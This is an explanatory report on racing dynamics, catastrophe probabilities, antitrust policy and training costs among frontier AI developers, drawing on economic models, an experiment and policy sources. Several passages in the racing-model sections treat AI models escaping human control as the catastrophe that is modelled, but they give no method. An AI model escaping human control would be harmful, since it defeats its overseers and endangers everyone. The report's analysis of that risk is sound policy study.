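If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability would be 53.6% if developers raced and 4.1% if they followed a common rule. Racing developers would respond to the requirement by raising their research share to 75%, which would undo part of the benefit.

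The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first counts all the damage its own research might do, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%.

The numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the research share of 50%, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose that share. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results.

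Lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% shrinks the gap between racing and the common rule from 69 points to 21, and the contest then accounts for 44% of that smaller gap on average. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, makes racing developers settle at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably raise them.

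The common rule is also not necessarily the best policy for society. Its research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and it maximises the developers' joint profits without counting what everyone else would lose by waiting almost six years for better AI.

### How the number of developers changes the result

In Gan's main calculation, two developers each use 11% of their compute for research, three use 50%, and four or five use 95%, which is everything left after safety. A single developer has no competitors and bears the whole loss, so it behaves as it would under the common rule. The table compares the resulting risks with those Armstrong and colleagues found for fully hostile teams.

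| Number of developers | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% |

The similar numbers are a coincidence, because the models rest on quite different assumptions. The pattern they share is more informative: most of the danger arrives with the second developer, and each developer after the fourth makes little difference. If so, going from today's seven or so developers to five would reduce the danger very little. The models support having a single developer much more strongly than having slightly fewer than today.

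Gan's main calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the developers, so adding one changes their incentives but adds no danger of its own. Gan also tried assuming that each developer adds its own danger, which may be more realistic because each trains a separate model that might escape control. The incentive created by the prize is then strongest with three developers and weakens as more join, which can lower research shares.

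By Gan's formula, developers in this version would choose the same speed whether there were two or five of them, but the total hazard *H* would be two and a half times as large with five. The probability of catastrophe rose with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, from one to five. On this assumption, reducing the field from five to four would lower the probability of catastrophe even if nobody slowed down.

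### Sharing findings instead of reducing the field

In Gan's model, publishing research can also stop the race without removing any developers. If every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each developer's research also moves all the others forward, so each developer weighs the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner. The developers slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

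Real releases fall well short of this. Any delay before publication restores part of the head start, developers can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Open weights may also reveal little about how a developer trained its system. The model assumes that compute keeps growing regardless, so it does not explain who would pay for research that competitors get for free. It also considers only the danger of AI escaping human control, leaving out the danger that people might misuse published findings.

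Restraint by one developer reduces the probability of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Safety audits without a limit on speed, like those in the White House accord, would not slow the race in the model.

A common rule would raise questions of competition law. Gan thinks the model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model does not include prices or customer demand, so it cannot prove that exempting such limits from antitrust law would be harmless. A rule that slows everyone equally also leaves the prize in place, so a developer could still gain by secretly breaking it.

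### When two rivals hold back without a rule

Two companies can avoid racing even if they care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed between zero and a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed *g*, below the companies' maximum. A disaster becomes possible only when the better of the two companies' AI models gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

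A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's rises. What the companies do depends on the hazard they would face if they raced:

| Hazard from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent joint restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Restraint, but not constant racing |

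Greater danger makes restraint easier, because both companies have more to lose. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off holding back together. Yet in one example where the rival always races, a company with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Neither company can end such a race alone, although it would lose little by trying.

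Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its internal models for some time before releasing them, it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could help.

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information. For two fully hostile teams, the risk is 1/2 if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, and 2/3 if everyone knows every team's capability. Their teams choose a safety level only once, so information mainly shows a leader how small its lead is. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, so each can deter the other from speeding up. This seems closer to how frontier developers behave, since they release new models every few months. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, so it doesn't settle whether adding a third would make companies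 stop holding back.

### An experiment with people

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

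The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared it. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The results about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers chose afterwards. The clearest of these results is that when the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe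 next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, participants who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, being further ahead was associated with a slightly higher estimated chance of playing unsafe again.

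Unsafe development also paid better in every round, whatever the opponent did. Two unsafe players earned 2 units each per round, while two safe players earned 1. Some participants may therefore have chosen unsafe development for the extra money rather than out of fear of defeat. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody could cause a shared catastrophe. Most importantly for the argument about numbers, there were always two competitors. The experiment supports the idea that people copy a reckless rival, but it provides no evidence that five rivals are more reckless than two.

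### What the models leave out

Rivals can also make each other too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release a product early or test it first. A large advantage for the first to release can push both to release too soon, especially if their technologies are so similar that their products are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. But if testing reveals little and one company's release would show whether the other's product is safe, each may wait for its rival to take the risk. Fewer companies then release early than would maximise their joint profits.

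The racing models largely leave out competitors' ability to learn from each other's mistakes. Rival developers also have the skill to find faults in each other's products and a commercial reason to publicise them. An extra developer may therefore make faults easier to find, unless its own models have the same faults.

These analyses also mostly leave out customers. In Gan's analysis, developers gain nothing from serving customers, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, they earn more whenever their models become more capable, however dangerous that makes the models. In practice, a bank can drop a supplier whose model leaks its data, and can do so more easily when there are other good models. This gives developers in a larger field a reason to prevent faults that customers can see. It gives them much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, because customers cannot easily tell which developer is running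 the greater risk.

The models also tend to flatter a single developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is perfectly safe, because caution costs it nothing. Choi and colleagues instead found that a monopolist releases a product at the right time for society only under a particular condition:

harm the company does not pay for / harm it pays for = benefit to customers / company's profit

If customers gain three times as much as the company does, for example, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it pays for less, it has too strong an incentive to release early. Reducing the number of developers to one would not solve this problem.

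Making developers pay more for the harm they cause could slow a race without removing any of them. Tan's *The Suicide Region* shows, in another racing model, that enough liability can make waiting worthwhile again. In practice, liability may be too weak a threat. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many companies worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare and uncertain lawsuit. A catastrophe could also bankrupt a developer long before it had paid for all the damage. The article therefore suggests compulsory catastrophe insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand minimum precautions from every developer they cover.

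## The case for leaving the number to the market

Some people think governments should not aim for any particular number of frontier developers. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, defended this view in a June 2025 speech, *Antitrust and AI*. She argued that officials who try to impose their beliefs about "how many competitors there should be" are more likely to dampen innovation and help a foreign company win than to get the market they want.

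Holyoak would still enforce antitrust law against a company that shut out its rivals. She called the AI field "a competition enthusiast's paradise", but did not expect it to stay that way. As far as she knew, no company was making a profit from models alone. Once investors tire of losing tens of billions of dollars a year, she said, developers will face more pressure to consolidate. Leaving the number of developers to the market therefore means accepting that it may be small.

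### Changing leaders

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the first company with a new kind of product often has a monopoly only until others catch up. The article, written while Lina Khan chaired the FTC, cites eBay, Yahoo and MySpace, which once seemed unbeatable but lost ground to better products without help from regulators.

The lead in AI has changed hands much faster, and rivals had overtaken the October 2026 leader by mid-November. Casper (2026) reports in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* that Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new releases almost every week.

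But the internet examples leave out how long the new leaders lasted. Google replaced Yahoo as the leading search engine and has kept that position for more than two decades. Facebook replaced MySpace and is still the largest social network. A market can go through several leaders before one keeps the lead. The recent changes of leader in AI also took place among three companies that were already at the front, so they are poor evidence that a newcomer could join the leading group.

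The best model does not necessarily win the most customers. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, an essay for the Civitas Institute in Texas, Frazier (2026) puts OpenAI's share of consumer AI services at about 60%. Frazier favours a market-based approach but thinks consumers still have far too little choice.

Holyoak herself described how today's competition could mislead observers. In a strategy economists call "open early/closed late", a company first offers cheap, generous access so that others build their products on its platform, then raises prices or restricts access once it dominates the market. She thought AI was clearly in the open phase. Low prices might therefore reflect either healthy competition or a company's attempt to become dominant later.

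### The cost of a wrong intervention

Enforcers can err by leaving a harmful monopoly alone or by punishing a company that was competing fairly. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that the second mistake is usually worse, because high prices attract new competitors who eventually wear down a monopoly, while no similar process corrects a bad court ruling. Lawyers call this the error-cost argument.

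A simplified calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a wrong intervention and an unchecked monopoly do equal harm each year, and that a correct intervention ends the monopoly at once. If the intervention lasts *W* years and the monopoly would otherwise last *M* years, enforcers should act only when

probability that the monopoly is harmful > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If an order lasts ten years and the monopoly would have collapsed in two, enforcers need to be at least 83% sure. If the monopoly would have lasted 30 years, 25% is enough. The error-cost argument therefore depends on the claim that leaders soon lose their position.

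Enforcement mistakes are more likely in AI because it is hard to say which market a model belongs to. Holyoak asked whether models compete with search engines, photo editors, lawyers or psychiatrists. A company that looks dominant when a court counts only chatbots might look small when the court also counts search engines. The Cato Institute adds that regulators are poor at predicting where disruption will come from, and may protect outdated companies or entrench the first to enter the market.

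The history of the telegraph suggests that waiting to intervene can also do harm. Frazier recounts how Congress passed up an early chance to encourage competition, after which Western Union absorbed its rivals. Later interventions mostly failed, and some strengthened the company. Americans had no real alternative until another technology provided one decades later. Frazier also notes that sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States when sending twenty cost 25 cents in England, and credits European competition for the lower price. That comparison is weak because the British Post Office had run the country's inland telegraphs as a state monopoly since 1870.

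How long a mistake lasts also depends on the enforcement tool. A company that has merged its staff and models with a rival's is hard to split again, but an agency that wrongly blocks a merger can allow a later one if both companies survive. The error-cost argument is strong against break-ups and much weaker against blocking a merger between two leading developers.

### The prospect of a sale

Because few start-ups grow into large independent companies, many investors hope to sell theirs to a bigger one. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of becoming worth $2 billion and a 30% chance of selling for $200 million. Its expected value is $160 million, of which $60 million comes from the possible sale. If regulators blocked every sale, the expected value would fall by 37.5%, and some investors would stay away. If regulators blocked only the largest buyers, and others would pay $120 million, it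 would fall by 15%.

The Cato Institute points out that AI start-ups raised over $4.7 billion in venture capital in February 2024 alone, and that some of them would probably be bought. It argues that investors would be unlikely to invest so much if the winners had already been decided. But an investor who hopes to sell a start-up to a dominant company has a reason to fund it even in a monopolised market, so heavy investment does not prove that the market is competitive. Much of the money also went to companies that were not trying to train frontier models.

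A sale can also remove the competitor that the investment created. Judging whether the extra start-ups make up for those that disappear requires data on past deals. The answer may differ for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that losing one matters more than losing one of hundreds of application makers.

### Safety rules as barriers to entry

Safety rules can keep competitors out because much of the cost of complying is the same for companies of any size. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million.

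*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the technology adviser Eric Miller, applies this argument to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that Anthropic could afford the tests and the staff to handle complex rules, while a ten-person start-up could not. He compares this to drug companies writing the approval rules for cheaper copies of their own medicines.

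Frazier points out that regulators of medicines often treat the risks of a new product as worse than the familiar risks of existing ones, even when the new product is safer overall. The same bias in AI regulation might lead developers to stick to approved training methods and avoid safer ones that regulators do not yet understand.

However, ten-person start-ups do not train frontier models. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually pay for safety tests too, and legislators can exempt smaller companies, as California's SB 53 already does from its heavier duties. For developers above the law's revenue threshold, a $5 million cost would be at most 1% of revenue. Frazier also welcomes the law's disclosure requirements, because customers cannot choose safer models without information about them.

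Miller's argument is more convincing for open-weight models. A developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards, so it may be harder to show that such a model is safe. A strict testing rule might lead Moonshot or Amazon to keep its best models private. The number of developers would stay the same, but customers would lose models they could run without the developer's permission.

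Amodei also asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree to slow down, which made officials more suspicious. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports Ferguson saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Some critics who want more government involvement share his distrust. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" but still propose a way to organise safety talks. Even if Anthropic would profit from a rule, the rule could still be necessary, though it would deserve close examination.

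### US policy since 2025

The Trump administration wrote part of this view into its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to ensure they did not rely on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that had the same effect. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) reported that the review covered more than a dozen orders, decrees and injunctions.

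Its first known result was a consumer protection case. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In December 2024 the FTC approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering its review-writing service. A year later, in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency cancelled the settlement. It found that the original complaint had not shown that anyone used the tool to publish a fake review, or that Rytr knew of such use. *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, notes that the FTC rarely reopens a settlement unless the company asks it to.

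There is no public sign that the review ended or narrowed an antitrust investigation, although the FTC can close one without announcing it. The obvious candidate for closing or narrowing was the inquiry into Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses, which began under Khan. When the plan came out, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft stood to gain from it. But the FTC then stepped up the inquiry. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the agency had sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors.

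The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft made its software harder to use on rival clouds and how it bundled AI with Windows and Office. Some of the agency's earlier questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which could have removed a potential competitor. The agency had not decided whether to bring a case.

The review accompanied a narrower approach to consumer protection. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the FTC no longer acts against AI tools merely because someone might misuse them, but still pursues companies that lie about what their products can do. One such case, against the business software company Air AI, led to a proposed $18 million judgment.

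The government's restraint did not extend to new models. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked developers to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the White House then imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from releasing its newest models and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said this amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases".

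Officials returned to a voluntary approach with the White House accord of 29 September. The next day, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating possible dangers to consumers across the industry. Since 2025, then, the US government has set no target for the number of developers, but it has been willing to interfere with what they release.

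### How to tell that the market has stopped working

Those who would leave the number of developers to the market do not name a minimum. When an interviewer asked Ferguson whether four or five were enough, he declined to say. He thought it was a good sign that competitive models seemed to be getting cheaper to build. He worried more that monopolies in chips, energy or construction might squeeze developers, or that a company might buy control of a vital supplier.

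These worries overlap with those of antimonopolists, but the two sides would read some of the same events differently. Their published arguments suggest roughly the following:

| Event | Supporters of the market | Supporters of more developers |
|---|---|---|
| One developer leads for years because its models are better | Competition has worked | The leader may have too much power |
| Developers merge after funding dries up | Acceptable unless a merger breaks the law | A failure that enforcers should have prevented |
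| A dominant developer cuts off applications that compete with its own | A reason to investigate | A failure that calls for equal-access rules |
| Chip or cloud companies squeeze developers | A reason to sue if they are abusing a monopoly | A danger that already justifies new rules |

The most useful test would be a slowdown in investment, which Holyoak expects. If the surviving developers then raised prices or restricted access and no new competitor appeared, supporters of the market would have to reconsider. So would antimonopolists if two or three developers survived and still kept prices low and access open, although their concern about political power would remain. People who fear a race may see a new model every week as a sign that the market is failing, if developers keep up that pace by cutting their safety tests short.

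## What training costs and investment allow

The number of frontier developers the market can support depends on what frontier training costs, what customers will pay, and how long investors will cover the difference. If the market can support only two, blocking a merger between the second and the third may just delay the failure of one of them. Enforcers have much more influence over how many survive if the market can support ten.

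### Why costs favour a few leaders

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave an early economic argument for expecting few developers at the frontier. Training a general model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays before it has any customers. Adapting the model to a particular job costs much less, and answering one question costs very little. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the developer must earn $1 per use to recover that cost if people use it a billion times, but only one cent if they use it 100 billion times. A newcomer with few customers therefore has higher average costs than a leader with many.

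General models also create economies of scope: one company can supply several products more cheaply than separate companies could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a company that sells both services pays for training once, while two specialists would each have to pay for it. Newcomers also have to compete for chips, data and experienced researchers that the leaders already have.

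Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where developers can use smaller models, cheaper chips and engineers who are easier to hire.

The original GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in 2023, but within about a year the frontier looked much more crowded. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4. The leading models were also closely matched. In blind votes, OpenAI's best model had about a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's.

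Korinek and Vipra thought the competition might not last. When products are so similar, rivals cut prices until they barely cover the cost of running the models, which leaves little to pay for training. In many internet platform markets, companies lost heavily for years before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The fierce competition of 2024 could therefore still leave only a few developers.

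### How many developers a market can pay for

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market can support, unless the market grows too. The Cournot model used earlier for prices can show how quickly this happens. Let *M* be the yearly profit, before training costs, that a monopolist would earn. If *n* identical companies share the market, both the markup and each company's sales shrink in proportion to *n* + 1, so each company earns

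4*M* / (*n* + 1)²

Each company can pay a yearly training cost of *F* only if this is at least *F*. The largest number of companies that can survive is therefore the whole number at or just below

2√(*M*/*F*) − 1

If *M* is $36 billion and *F* is $1 billion, the market can support 11 developers. It can support five if training costs four times as much, and three if training costs nine times as much.

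Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Year | Training cost | Developers if the market stays the same size | If it doubles every year | If it grows 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | 11 | 11 | 11 |
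| 1 | $3.5 billion | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | $12.3 billion | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | $42.9 billion | 0 | 4 | 11 |

The zero means that even a monopolist could not recover the cost. Developers would presumably stop increasing their spending before then, since they choose how large a model to train. Costs can keep growing at this rate only while investors expect the market to grow with them.

The result also depends on how companies compete. If customers saw all models as identical and always bought the cheapest, competition between just two developers would push prices down to running costs, and only one could survive. If customers had strong preferences for different models, the market might support more developers than the table shows. Blocking a merger helps only if the market can support both companies. In the third column, even if an agency kept five developers separate in year 1, at least three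 of them would give up frontier training by year 2.

### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib, whose count of "three and a half" frontier players appeared earlier, deny that AI is a natural monopoly. By the usual definition, an industry is one if a single company can supply any quantity *Q* more cheaply than two companies that split it:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂), where *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ = *Q*

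Taken literally, this condition is easy to satisfy, because two developers would each pay for training. Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that OpenAI spends $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for users. One company would spend $6 billion, and two companies serving the same users would spend $7 billion in total, or 17% more. Goldstein and Salib argue that what matters is the size of the fixed cost relative to the market. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would not keep out a well-funded rival.

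That comparison makes entry look cheaper than it is. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses mainly to spending on research and growth, but a rival that wants to reach the frontier has to pay for research too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and hardware for 47 to 67%.

The rest of Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on three features of the industry. The first is fast following. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, and Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that this halves training costs every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a company that spends much less than the leader can still come close. For example, if a model's error rate is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's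 compute would have an error rate only 12% higher.

Matching a leader's model costs less than building it first, but the cost rises every year. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year. Combined with the eight-month halving, this means that matching a model six months later costs about half as much as the original. By then, the leader is spending nearly twice as much on its newest model, so the follower pays about a quarter of the leader's current cost. That fraction stays the same, so the follower's cost also grows 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier run costs $1 billion today, the follower pays about $260 million now and about $3.2 billion two years later.

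DeepSeek's V3 shows how much a developer can save by waiting longer. Its final training run cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Under the trends above, the cost would have fallen to about $8 million in that time. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now reuse what DeepSeek learned.

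The second feature is a change in how models improve, which makes user data less of an advantage. Goldstein and Salib say that developers now rely mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method depends more on good practice problems than on a large number of users. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering.

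This is a stronger reply to Narechania and Sitaraman than to Korinek and Vipra, who already thought user data played a minor role and worried more about a different feedback loop. A developer with the best private model can use it to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. If the work does not get harder too quickly, a small lead could grow until nobody else can catch up. Reinforcement learning does not prevent this, and practice problems that are expensive to build add to the fixed cost.

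The third feature is that some market power can encourage innovation. Goldstein and Salib draw on the 2025 Nobel laureates in economics Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Companies have little reason to innovate if they have no competitors or if they cannot profit from an improvement. About four leaders with followers close behind might therefore be near the ideal, because each leader earns high profits for a few months and then has to innovate again. People worried about racing see that pressure to innovate as the problem. This argument for market power is a reason to leave a concentrated market alone, and it would apply even if AI were a natural monopoly.

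Both sides expect few developers at the front and many behind them, and they disagree mainly about whether the followers can keep the leaders' prices down. If the followers can, customers may not need more frontier developers. But followers don't necessarily limit the leaders' political influence. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have no market power and profit margins of 1%, yet each has $10 trillion in annual revenue.

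### How far the followers trail

Raschka's measurements provide some support for fast following. Amazon published the weights of Ergo in December 2026, 175 days after publicly available closed models had reached the same score. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, the lag was 64 days. Lags for older releases fall in the same range: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. At Epoch AI's growth rate, frontier training costs rose nearly twentyfold between the Llama and Ergo releases, yet the lag shows no clear upward trend.

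Other measures give somewhat different lags. Epoch AI's index puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers of open models tune them more closely to those tests. If so, public scores understate the lag.

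The gap in points is even less stable. In October it jumped from 3 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index. Just before that jump, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much to use as the leading closed model.

A short lag limits how long a leader can charge a premium. If customers switched as soon as an equally good open model appeared, a developer with a 64-day lead would have to earn about $16 million a day above its running costs to recover the cost of a $1 billion training run. With a 175-day lead, it would need about $6 million a day. But many customers stay because they trust the supplier, have built their products around its model, or want its next one. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It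 counts four substantial providers of closed models and far more developers of open ones.

### What the largest training runs cost

Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly what their newest models cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive training run with a published estimate cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That means the cost doubled each year, much slower growth than Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost would have risen 65-fold. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since the chart can include only models that Epoch AI knows enough about to estimate their cost.

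Estimates for a single model can differ just as much. The April 2024 draft of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* put the cost of Google's first Gemini at about $630 million, three-quarters of it for compute. The November version put the compute at $130 million. According to the draft, one model could cost $1 trillion before 2030 if costs kept tripling every year. If the cost instead started at $500 million in mid-2026 and multiplied by 3.5 each year, it would reach about $75 billion by mid-2030, which few companies could afford.

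The final training run is also a small part of what a frontier developer needs. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres that also run models for customers. xAI owns the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta is building one that should have more than twice that capacity by January 2028. A site of this size takes about two years to build, so a newcomer without one has to rent.

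Epoch AI's figures also suggest that the supply of chips limits the number of developers. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, each year's new chips could support half as many frontier-sized runs as the previous year's. Developers can delay this limit by using a larger share of their chips for training or by training for longer, but not indefinitely.

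### Who is paying

The leading developers have raised enough money to keep training models for some time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported on 4 December that Anthropic had raised $119.5 billion by selling shares to the public and to private investors. That would pay for more than 100 training runs at $1 billion each. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion some had expected but about four times its value in February. OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering its target.

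Goldstein and Salib cite reports of the previous large funding rounds, both in February 2026, in which OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. They also cite a March report that OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. These sums are far larger than the known cost of any single training run, which supports Goldstein and Salib's claim about the size of the market. They do not show that either company makes a profit after paying for research, staff and data centres.

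Some of this money comes from suppliers such as Amazon, which rents out compute, and Nvidia, which sells chips. They expect to get part of it back when developers buy their products. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that then spends $8 billion on the supplier's products, the developer has only $2 billion to spend elsewhere. The announced total therefore overstates how much independent investors are willing to risk. The supplier may also gain influence over the developer, depending on the terms. Government money raises a similar problem, since a state may keep a developer going when customers and private investors would not.

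### Entrants and exits since 2022

Raising money does not guarantee that a company will become a frontier developer. The table lists some of the best-known companies that have tried to train leading general models since 2022, including several that never raised $1 billion. "The seven" are the developers within roughly six months of the leader in December 2026.

| Developer | Raised over $1 billion? | How close it came | What happened |
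|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Led the October 2026 ranking | Listed on the stock market in late 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | Third in blind votes 17 months after its founding; one of the seven | Became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026 |
| Moonshot | Yes | 64 days behind in November 2026; one of the seven | Still trains its own models |
| Mistral | Yes | Third on a knowledge test in February 2024; not one of the seven | Still trains its own models |
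| Cohere | Yes | Not one of the seven | Concentrates on business customers |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Not one of the seven | Founded in 2024 to work on superintelligence without selling products first |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes | Not one of the seven | Founded in 2025; its first product helps customers adapt other developers' models |
| Inflection | Yes | Fourth on the February 2024 test | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024; turned to business software |
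| 01.AI | No | Fifth on the February 2024 test | Stopped training very large models in 2025; turned to applications |
| Adept | No | Never among the leaders | Amazon hired its founders and many of its staff in 2024 |
| Character.AI | No | Never among the leaders | Google hired its founders in 2024; now builds on other developers' models |
| Meta | Used its own money | One of the seven | Still trains its own models |
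| Amazon | Used its own money | 175 days behind in December 2026; one of the seven | Still trains its own models |
| DeepSeek | Used its parent company's money | Caught up with GPT-4o in late 2024 | Still trains its own models |

An agency that had used the February 2024 test results to pick the most promising challengers to protect might well have chosen the wrong ones. In those results, which come from Korinek and Vipra's April draft, OpenAI and Google were far ahead of everyone else, followed by Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI, all slightly ahead of Anthropic. A month later, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Anthropic went on to lead the October 2026 ranking.

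Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of training helped push Inflection, Adept and Character.AI into their deals. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023, one of the largest in the industry at the time but only about 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale three years later. Yet xAI and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, got close to the frontier during the same period, so rising costs did not keep out every new developer.

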